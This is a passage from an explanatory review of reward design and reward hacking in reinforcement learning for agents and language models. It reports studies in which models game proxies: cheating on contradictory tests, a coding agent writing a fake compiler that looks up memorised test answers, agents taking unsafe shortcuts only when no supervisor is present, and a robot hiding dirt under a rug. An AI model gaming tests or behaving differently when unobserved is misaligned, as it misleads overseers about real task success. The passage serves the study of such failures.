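An agent that books flights or repairs software may take many turns, in each of which it sends a message or calls a tool such as a search engine. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that a reward given at the end is harder to assign to particular decisions when there are more turns. Many researchers therefore derive signals for individual turns from the final results. GiGPO, for example, compares actions that agents took in the same state, and SPA-RL divides the final reward among the steps.

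Rewards that designers write for each turn can make an agent perform worse. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a customer service agent and found that simple per-turn rewards lowered its performance by up to 14 percentage points. The rewards did not reliably separate successful conversations from failed ones, so some training updates went in the wrong direction. For example, a reward for looking up a customer's record gives no useful guidance if the agent does this as often in failed conversations as in successful ones. Modecrua and colleagues propose checking recorded conversations for actions that distinguish success from failure, and setting the rewards accordingly.

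*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) also found no reliable gain. A language model scored each turn of a Qwen3-4B agent, and this score replaced the usual advantage based on the whole conversation. Results on two sets of tasks changed by less than a point, while results on multi-turn tasks fell from 35.62 to 33.00. This may be partly because the formula turned a score r of 0 or more into an advantage of (r + 1)/2, so even a turn that scored 0 became more likely. The paper calls this design naive.

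Several recent systems limit how much an agent can collect by taking more turns:

- *AdaReasoner* (2026) averages the scores for tool calls and adds the average to a reward for the final answer. One format error in any turn reduces the whole reward to zero.
- *CM2* (2026) checks many detailed criteria in each turn but assigns rewards sparsely, to keep training stable.
- *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives each tool call either 0 or −1, so the agent can't earn anything from that term by making more calls.

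*Lean4AgenticRL* needs this penalty because it also rewards good working habits, as judged by a language model. An agent can meet a requirement for repeated repair attempts by running the same test command several times, so automatic rules check for repeated commands and commands that do nothing. As with Clip, a term that can only lower the reward may lead an agent to make too few calls, so the reward for finishing the task has to outweigh the penalty.

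Averaging also does not correct errors in the scores themselves. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored every reply in a conversation, and the agent trained on the mean. Averaging kept extra replies from automatically adding reward, but the agent still learned to ask several questions at once and to offer lists of options, because the reward model overrated both. It had learned the same habits when trained on single replies.

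### Partial credit for code

Programs are usually checked against a set of tests, so a natural reward gives partial credit for passing some of them. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) also rewards programs before they pass any tests, with a total of 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This helps a model whose programs often crash, but a program that prints one irrelevant word earns more than half of the full reward.

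Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether rewarding programs for the share of tests they pass produces a better final model than rewarding them only for passing every test. They used three models and two algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. Both algorithms compare answers within a group, but RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. Each run lasted 768 updates, and each update used 16 programs for each of 64 problems. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

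| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

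Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO, but the gain disappeared later. With RLOO, even the early gain was small. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO magnifies small differences in partial credit when it divides by the standard deviation.

The partial rewards were dense. Among groups with at least two different rewards, 47.2% of programs earned a reward between 0 and 1. To find out why this did not help, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which none of the sampled programs passed every test. They made one small update with the partial rewards and measured whether it made a known correct program more likely. On average, the probability hardly changed, because some samples raised it and others lowered it.

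One problem was to replace each cell of a grid with the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied all the cells together and divided by each one. The numbers became so large that it ran out of time, but it still passed 84% of the tests. Another program used a better method but had a fixable logical error and passed fewer tests. GRPO therefore made the brute-force approach more likely and the other program less likely. According to a language model that judged the samples, this kind of conflict occurred in 57.4% of the 392 problems. In the earlier example of a robot with five subtasks, each success was necessary for the next, but passing 84% of the tests with the wrong method may bring a program no closer to passing them all.

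*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that counting passed tests equally introduces a bias, and weights tests by their difficulty. Li and colleagues used their own scheme to weight harder tests more heavily and solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt, no better than with the all-or-nothing reward. Using partial credit for the first third of training and then switching to all-or-nothing gave 40.6%. All their models could solve a fair share of the problems by the end of training with the all-or-nothing reward, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks where full success is extremely rare, such as the FlowFree puzzles on which partial credit helped the video model.

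## Terms that stand in for the goal

The brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests earned most of the credit without being close to a solution. The share of tests passed was a *proxy*, a measurement that a designer rewards in place of the goal. Most shaping terms are proxies for progress. A task reward can also be a proxy if the designer cannot measure the goal, or assumes that a convenient score will do, as with the points in CoastRunners. Caps and one-time bonuses do not solve this problem, because an agent can exploit a proxy without collecting the same reward twice.

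Suppose a designer wants a robot to clean floors. A reward for running quietly fails at every skill level, because cleaning makes noise and the robot gets quieter by cleaning less. A reward for the weight of dirt in the bag works at first, because a clumsy robot can fill its bag only from the floor. A more skilful robot may learn to get more dirt from a flowerpot. This proxy tracks the goal only under weak optimisation, while the agent cannot yet find or carry out behaviours that raise the reward without cleaning the floor. It is harder to catch than the reward for quietness, because early tests look good.

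In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so generating more answers optimises the proxy harder. The proxies were reward models trained on the preferences of another reward model, which served as the true reward. As the number of answers grew, the true reward fell from the start with some proxies and rose to a peak before falling with others. In a few cases it stayed flat or fell, before rising suddenly at large numbers of answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar change during training. High proxy scores go with real quality early on, but later the model produces unfamiliar kinds of output, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

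### Stacking one brick on another

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The task reward was 1 for every step on which the bricks were stacked, and the researchers added smaller rewards for the earlier stages.

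| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Moving the fingers towards the first brick | 0 to 0.125, depending on distance |
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying the first brick towards the second | 0.25 to 0.5, depending on distance |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With the task reward alone, the arm never learned to stack, so the experiment can't show how much the added rewards sped up learning. An extra reward for grasping taught the arm to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still did not stack. Only the full set of rewards led to stacking, in under 10 million steps. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the added rewards by starting each episode at a random point along a run by an already trained controller. The arm then learned within a million steps,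 but this method needs a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task.

Three earlier versions of the reward had failed. In one, the arm learned a grasp that earned the reward for lifting but was unsuitable for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the final rewards, holding the brick in place earns up to 0.5 per step and a stacked brick earns 1. If the arm has no time for a second attempt, and we ignore the small reward for reaching, letting go raises the expected reward only when it succeeds more than half the time.

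*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces this kind of failure to a confusion between reward and value. Holding a brick is valuable because it leads to stacking, but the designer rewards it as if it were an end in itself. In the paper's main example, reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then needs a very long time to reach it again. If staying at an intermediate goal gives M/20 per step, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying there whenever each trip to the final goal takes more than 20 steps.

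In the third failure, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it because Popov and colleagues had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to DeepMind's 2020 account, this point was on the bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down. If the same faulty height had been used as a potential, it could have misled the arm's exploration without changing which behaviour was best.

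### When stronger agents do worse

A designer might hope that a better agent would make up for a rough proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulations: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each and nine faulty proxies of three types:

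- *Misweighting*: the proxy contains the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- *Ontological*: the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- *Scope*: the proxy measures the right quantity in too few places or for too short a time.

Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

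| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Scope | Sudden drop |
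| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No drop |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No drop |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No drop |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Drop, but not sudden |

The average-speed proxy shows how a sudden drop can happen. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other traffic, while larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 25 metres per second, and letting one more in would slow all 21 cars to 22 metres per second. If the extra car stops instead, the average speed is 23.8 metres per second, so stopping scores higher on the proxy even though it leaves the car's passengers stuck. Testing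 a network that can merge but has not discovered stopping would not reveal this problem.

Whether the insulin result was an improvement depends on whose goal is used to judge it. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on a patient who wants the lowest total cost, and by that measure the treatment got worse.

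Network size was only one measure of an agent's strength, and training time was another. The Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell.

Checking that a proxy predicts the true reward would not have ruled out these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards across 30 runs of the same policy in each of four simulations. It was positive in three of them, even when training on the proxy lowered the true reward. The correlation describes only behaviour the agent already shows, and training can produce new behaviour. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported was at best slightly better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

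### Later tests with language models

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. But their networks were small and trained for one task, and later tests of language models do not show a single trend.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

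The trend ran the other way in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 large projects, such as writing a database. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between pass rates on the two sets was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. The gap overstates deliberate exploitation because it also includes honest mistakes. A weak model, for example, may build features that work separately but fail together.

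A more skilled model is better able to find an honest solution that passes every test in *SpecBench*, but no such solution exists in *ImpossibleBench*. The motorway task had an honest solution, but the exploit scored higher, and only the larger networks found the exploit.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) trained models on the proxy, which neither benchmark did. It used four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds described in text. In one world, taking a shortcut lowers the visible reward only while a supervisor is present, but a hidden score always counts it as unsafe. After training with GRPO, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 on the visible reward and 10 on the hidden score. The 14-billion-parameter model scored higher on both, at about 40 and 25, but the gap was still about 15. The models had shown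 no such gap before training. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the unsafe policy.

The behavior of language models can also change suddenly with size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment, models hacked only above a certain size, and at that size they could also predict what the evaluator would accept. That ability did not determine how often a model hacked. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B Instruct was the best at predicting the evaluator but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

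### When two rewards never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could choose a proxy that is always safe to improve. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, raising the return on one reward can never lower the return on the other.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, but hackable if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning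 the attic 40% of the time earns 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks this policy lower even though it is better.

Their main theorem generalises this. It assumes the following:

1. The task has finitely many states and actions.
2. Each reward depends only on the current move, not on earlier ones.
3. The available policies include at least one whose action probabilities can all change slightly in any direction, as long as they still add up to 1 in each state.
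4. Neither reward gives the same return to every available policy.

Under these assumptions, two rewards that never conflict must rank all the available policies identically.

The proof uses the number of times a policy takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. A policy's return is the sum of each count times the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the counts. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small change in the counts raises one and lowers the other. The third assumption ensures that the agent can make that change.

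The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there is always a different, useful reward that never conflicts with the true one. PPO and GRPO adjust action probabilities, so this exception does not normally apply to them. Looking only at policies that score near the maximum on the proxy does not help either, because those policies can still vary slightly in every direction.

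Potential-based shaping passes the test because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. The corridor's bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right fails it, even though the best policy still goes to the goal. A robot that walks to cell 4 and then paces has a shaped return of 0.65, while one that chooses left or right with equal probability in every cell has a shaped return of 0.60. On the task reward, the pacing robot earns 0 and the random one earns 0.17, because the random one sometimes reaches the goal early enough to matter.

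This example also shows that the definition is strict enough to count any reversal, even one between two poor policies that training would soon leave behind. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their condition too restrictive and argues that a definition should exclude rewards unrelated to the goal and specify how low the true reward must fall. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for an imperfect proxy but does not predict how often training will go wrong or how much harm will result.

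### What happens to the things left out

Leaving something out of the reward can be far worse than ranking a few policies wrongly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the loss from such an omission can be as large as the environment allows. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but reward only the first two. As the system optimizes those two, the total value of all four rises at first, then falls below where it started.

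The theorem assumes the following:

1. People value every attribute, and all attributes compete for limited resources.
2. The proxy increases with some attributes and ignores at least one.
3. The agent pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
4. A large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. This typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or costs more.
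5. At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

Under the first three assumptions, if the agent settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum. If one were not, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Under all five assumptions, total value will end below any given level if the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough.

Suppose a system trades revenue a against well-being w. The total value is a + w, and the resource limit is eᵃ + eʷ ≤ 2. Zero is only a reference level, so either number can be negative. The designer rewards revenue alone.

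| Revenue a | Well-being w | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| −1.000 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.500 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.690 | −5.07 | −4.38 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 |

Revenue helps at first, and the total peaks at 0. After that, the agent gives up more and more well-being for ever smaller gains in revenue. In the last row, revenue rises by 0.003 and well-being falls by about 3.

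The result depends heavily on the agent optimising completely and on the low minimum for well-being. An agent that stopped at the second row would have done only good. If well-being could not fall below −1, the total would end at −0.51, the same as at the start. The result also depends on competition for resources, because an agent that could not affect well-being would produce real gains by raising revenue. Adding more terms does not by itself prevent the loss, since a reward that covers nine of ten attributes still gives the agent a reason to sacrifice the tenth.

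Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the agent leave every unrewarded attribute unchanged, which is hard without a list of those attributes. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it rewards whatever people currently care about most, relative to the resources it requires. This guarantees improvement if the agent changes the world slowly between revisions and does not waste resources. Without the second condition, the agent could destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

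### A cleaning robot and a faulty sensor

Other fixes keep the proxy but change how the agent trains on it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible proxies, so that the agent relies less on the faults of any one proxy. A designer who already knows the fault can instead penalise the behaviour that exploits it.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a penalty on a 5 by 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. The true reward is 1 for each patch that reaches the bin. The agent instead earns its reward from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. It earns 1 whenever the count rises by 1, so it earns the same for covering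 dirt as for picking it up, and nothing for putting it in the bin.

Osei also added potential-based shaping, using the distance to the next patch of dirt or to the bin. Shaping of this form does not change which policy is best, so keeping it separate from the sensor reward makes the fault easier to locate. This guarantee requires the potential to be 0 when time runs out, which Osei's formula does not specify. But with a discount factor of 0.95, any leftover potential after 40 steps would be discounted to only 13% of its size.

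After 500 episodes, the agent covered two patches of dirt and put nothing in the bin. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward each time the agent covered dirt, and 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. An agent trained with these penalties for 800 episodes covered nothing and put two of the four patches in the bin. Both agents finished with the same sensor count.

Unlike the first agent, the second also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent went back towards delivering nothing. The penalties alone were apparently not enough to teach it the longer route to the bin. Osei tested both agents on only one layout.

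Osei proved that the rise in the sensor count equals the number of patches delivered plus the number covered or still in the agent's hands at the end. For the second agent, the count rose by 3 and it delivered 2, so it must have finished with one patch undelivered, although Osei writes that it abandoned none. Discounting may explain why it didn't deliver the last patch. Picking up a patch on step 5 earns 1, while the penalty of 2 on step 40 is worth only 0.33 when discounted to step 5. Delivering a patch lets the agent pick up another, but that is no incentive when it has no time left to collect one.

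The same equation shows why the repair suits this grid so well. Subtracting 1 instead of 2 for each covered or undelivered patch would make the undiscounted total exactly equal to the true reward. Osei never gave the agent the true reward directly, but anyone who can list and detect every exploit in this world has enough information to calculate it. The equation also guarantees that if the program ended an episode after K such exploits, the number of patches delivered could fall short of the rise in the sensor count by at most K. Osei did not test this guarantee in training.

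## When one term can make up for another

A weighted sum can fail even when every term measures something the designer wants. An agent that does badly on one term can make up for it by doing well on others, which researchers call *compensation*. This is harmless if the terms are interchangeable, like income from two jobs, but harmful if one of them is essential, like telling someone with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance.

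### What a sum cannot require

Suppose a medical answer is useful only if it gives both the right drug and the right dose, and a language model earns a reward of 1 for each. The table compares three models.

| Model | Drug right | Dose right | Both right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| B | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1.1 |
| C | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1.1 |

Model A is useful five times as often as the others but earns less, because the average sum depends only on how often each part is right, not on how often both are right in the same answer. With any positive weights, at least one of B and C still earns more than A. For example, doubling the reward for the dose puts A ahead of B, with 1.5 against 1.2, but C then earns 2.1. Multiplying the two verdicts instead of adding them fixes the problem, because the product is 1 only when both parts are right.

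A large weight can stop minor criteria from making up for a missed essential criterion within one answer. If the essential criterion is worth 10 and nine minor criteria are worth 1 each, meeting all nine can't make up for missing the essential one. But training changes how often a model meets each criterion. Learning to meet all nine minor criteria every time can raise the average reward by as much as 9, which is more than the 8.5 lost if the share of answers meeting the essential criterion falls from 90% to 5%.

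A sum also gives the same reward for the same improvement, however hard it was to achieve. If a model meets criterion i with probability p_i, raising p_i by 0.1 adds 0.1w_i to the average reward. Training therefore tends to improve the easiest terms first. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

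### Checklists as rewards

Compensation matters most when a reward has many terms, and *rubric rewards* often have dozens. Developers use them for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion on a checklist. The usual reward is

R = Σ w_i s_i / (sum of the positive weights)

where s_i is 1 if the judge finds that criterion i applies and 0 otherwise. Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights, and the program keeps the total between 0 and 1.

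*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a simple example of compensation. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but has no heading or friendly closing. Another names the wrong city but has both. If correctness, the heading and the closing are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one scores 2/3. Overlapping criteria cause a related problem, because they can reward an answer several times for the same property.

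### Better coverage, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on such a sum. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 300 steps on medical questions with about 30 criteria each, and repeated the training three times. They then measured two scores on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

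Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5. The trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote about four times as much as before and often buried the important advice. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. One criterion was that the referral not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

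The researchers tested several explanations that do not involve the sum:

- **Length.** Halving the maximum answer length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.
- **The judge used for testing.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, so a difference between judges can't explain why one rose and the other fell. A judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, also gave the trained model a much lower appropriateness score, 14.4 against 33.7 before training.
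- **Drift from the original model.** A weak KL penalty, which discourages such drift, left appropriateness at 25.8. A penalty eight times as strong restored it to 49.3 but reduced coverage to 28.4, so the model had learned little.
- **The weights.** Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria left appropriateness at 25.3.
- **The data.** Ordinary supervised training on answers released with the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3.

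Language models that judged the medical answers without a rubric also tended to prefer the untrained model's. Among pairs where a judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. No physicians read these answers. On a separate set that physicians had already graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another, scoring 0.62 on a standard measure compared with their 0.65. For criteria on complex responses, the gap was wider, at 0.45 compared with 0.57.

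### Groups that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. A language model does the sorting once, before training, and rewrites each group as a short description. It also adds a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes an answer fail the whole group.

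To see how this changes the incentive, let p_i again be the probability of meeting criterion i, let W be the total weight of the checklist, and assume that the model meets the criteria independently. Under the sum, the average reward is Σ w_i p_i / W, and its rate of increase with p_i is

w_i / W

This rate is the same whatever else the answer contains. If group k has a total weight of W_k, the answer earns it with a probability equal to the product of all the p_j in the group. The rate of increase with p_i is then

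(W_k / W) × (product of the other probabilities in the group)

Suppose four equally weighted criteria make up a fifth of the checklist, and the model meets the three easy ones 90% of the time and the essential one 10% of the time. When the criteria are summed, expected reward rises at a rate of 0.05 with the probability of meeting any one of them. When they are multiplied as a group, the rate is 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.146 for the essential criterion and 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.016 for each easy one. The model then gains nine times as much from improving the essential criterion as from improving an easy one.

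The same formula shows that large groups bring back the sparse reward that partial credit was meant to replace. If a model meets each of ten grouped criteria half the time, independently of the others, it meets any given nine together in only one of 512 answers on average. Improving on the tenth therefore barely raises the expected reward.

To check these incentives before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The middle column uses ProRubric's groups but keeps the original wording of the criteria.

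| Edit | Sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, a model could delete the key advice, mention one more item and still gain about 6 points overall. Grouping largely removes the reward for the extra item, and the failure clauses penalize the needless test. Deleting the key advice still lowers the score only slightly under all three rewards. Based on the formula, this may be because an answer that already fails a group can't lose any more points there.

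### How much grouping recovered

After training, ProRubric had slightly higher coverage than the sum and scored 10.8 points higher on appropriateness. It recovered 38% of the loss but was still well below the untrained model.

| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
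| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit within groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

The model did about as well without strict "all or nothing" groups, either when it earned partial credit for a group or when the judge read the entire checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10. None of these versions adds up a separate verdict for every criterion. With a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets that GRPO compared, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

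Part of the remaining loss arises because a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails the group about recognising an emergency, which has a weight of 59, still earns 75% of the full reward if it passes the other three. The ProRubric model's answers also grew from an average of 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 after it, because adding material for another group could still raise the reward.

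The sum's effect varied by field. On four general criteria, including relevance and avoiding repetition, it lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered too. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions that rewards broad coverage, ProRubric scored 61.1, slightly below the sum's 62.9.

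### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar decline but explained it differently. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on summed medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on new questions and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which was too expensive to use throughout training.

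For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the training judge had been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

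*Rubric Dropout* attributes the problem to the model having a fixed target. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", appear in the rubrics for many prompts, so a model that finds that a bulleted summary satisfies the training judge is rewarded for that habit at every step. The method therefore removes a random share f of the criteria at each training step, keeping at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The method needs no extra judge calls, and testing always uses the full rubric.

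The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
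| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the later decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the largest model still lost 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than removing none. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differed, which lowered the medical score to 27.0.

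If a rubric states the same requirement in several ways, removing one version leaves the others. When each of three versions has a 50% chance of removal (f = 0.5), independent dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the whole requirement is removed 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across the six combinations of model and subject.

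The smaller gains are uncertain because almost every figure comes from one training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, which the team trained twice with independent 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, almost the same as without dropout. The two block-dropout runs averaged 25.9 and 25.1. The reported 2.8-point advantage for block dropout compares 25.9 with 23.1, but in the other pair of runs, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher. The largest model's science gains are more convincing because they are bigger.

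The mathematics of dropout leaves its mechanism open. Let d_k be the amount by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion k, after weighting. If the program removes each criterion independently with probability f, the answer's lead has

mean = (1 − f) Σ d_k and variance = f(1 − f) Σ d_k²

Dropout shrinks the mean reward by the same factor for every answer, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor, leaving only the noise. Suppose two answers each lead by 1, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. At f = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the single-criterion lead and about 0.16 for the broad one. Dropout therefore makes it harder to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion. But an answer padded with ten easy items also has a broad lead, while an answer that wins by getting one essential decision right has a noisy one. Dropout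 therefore doesn't directly prevent easy items from making up for a wrong essential decision. Yang and colleagues treat the variance argument as an intuition, not an established explanation.

### The sum, the judge or the target

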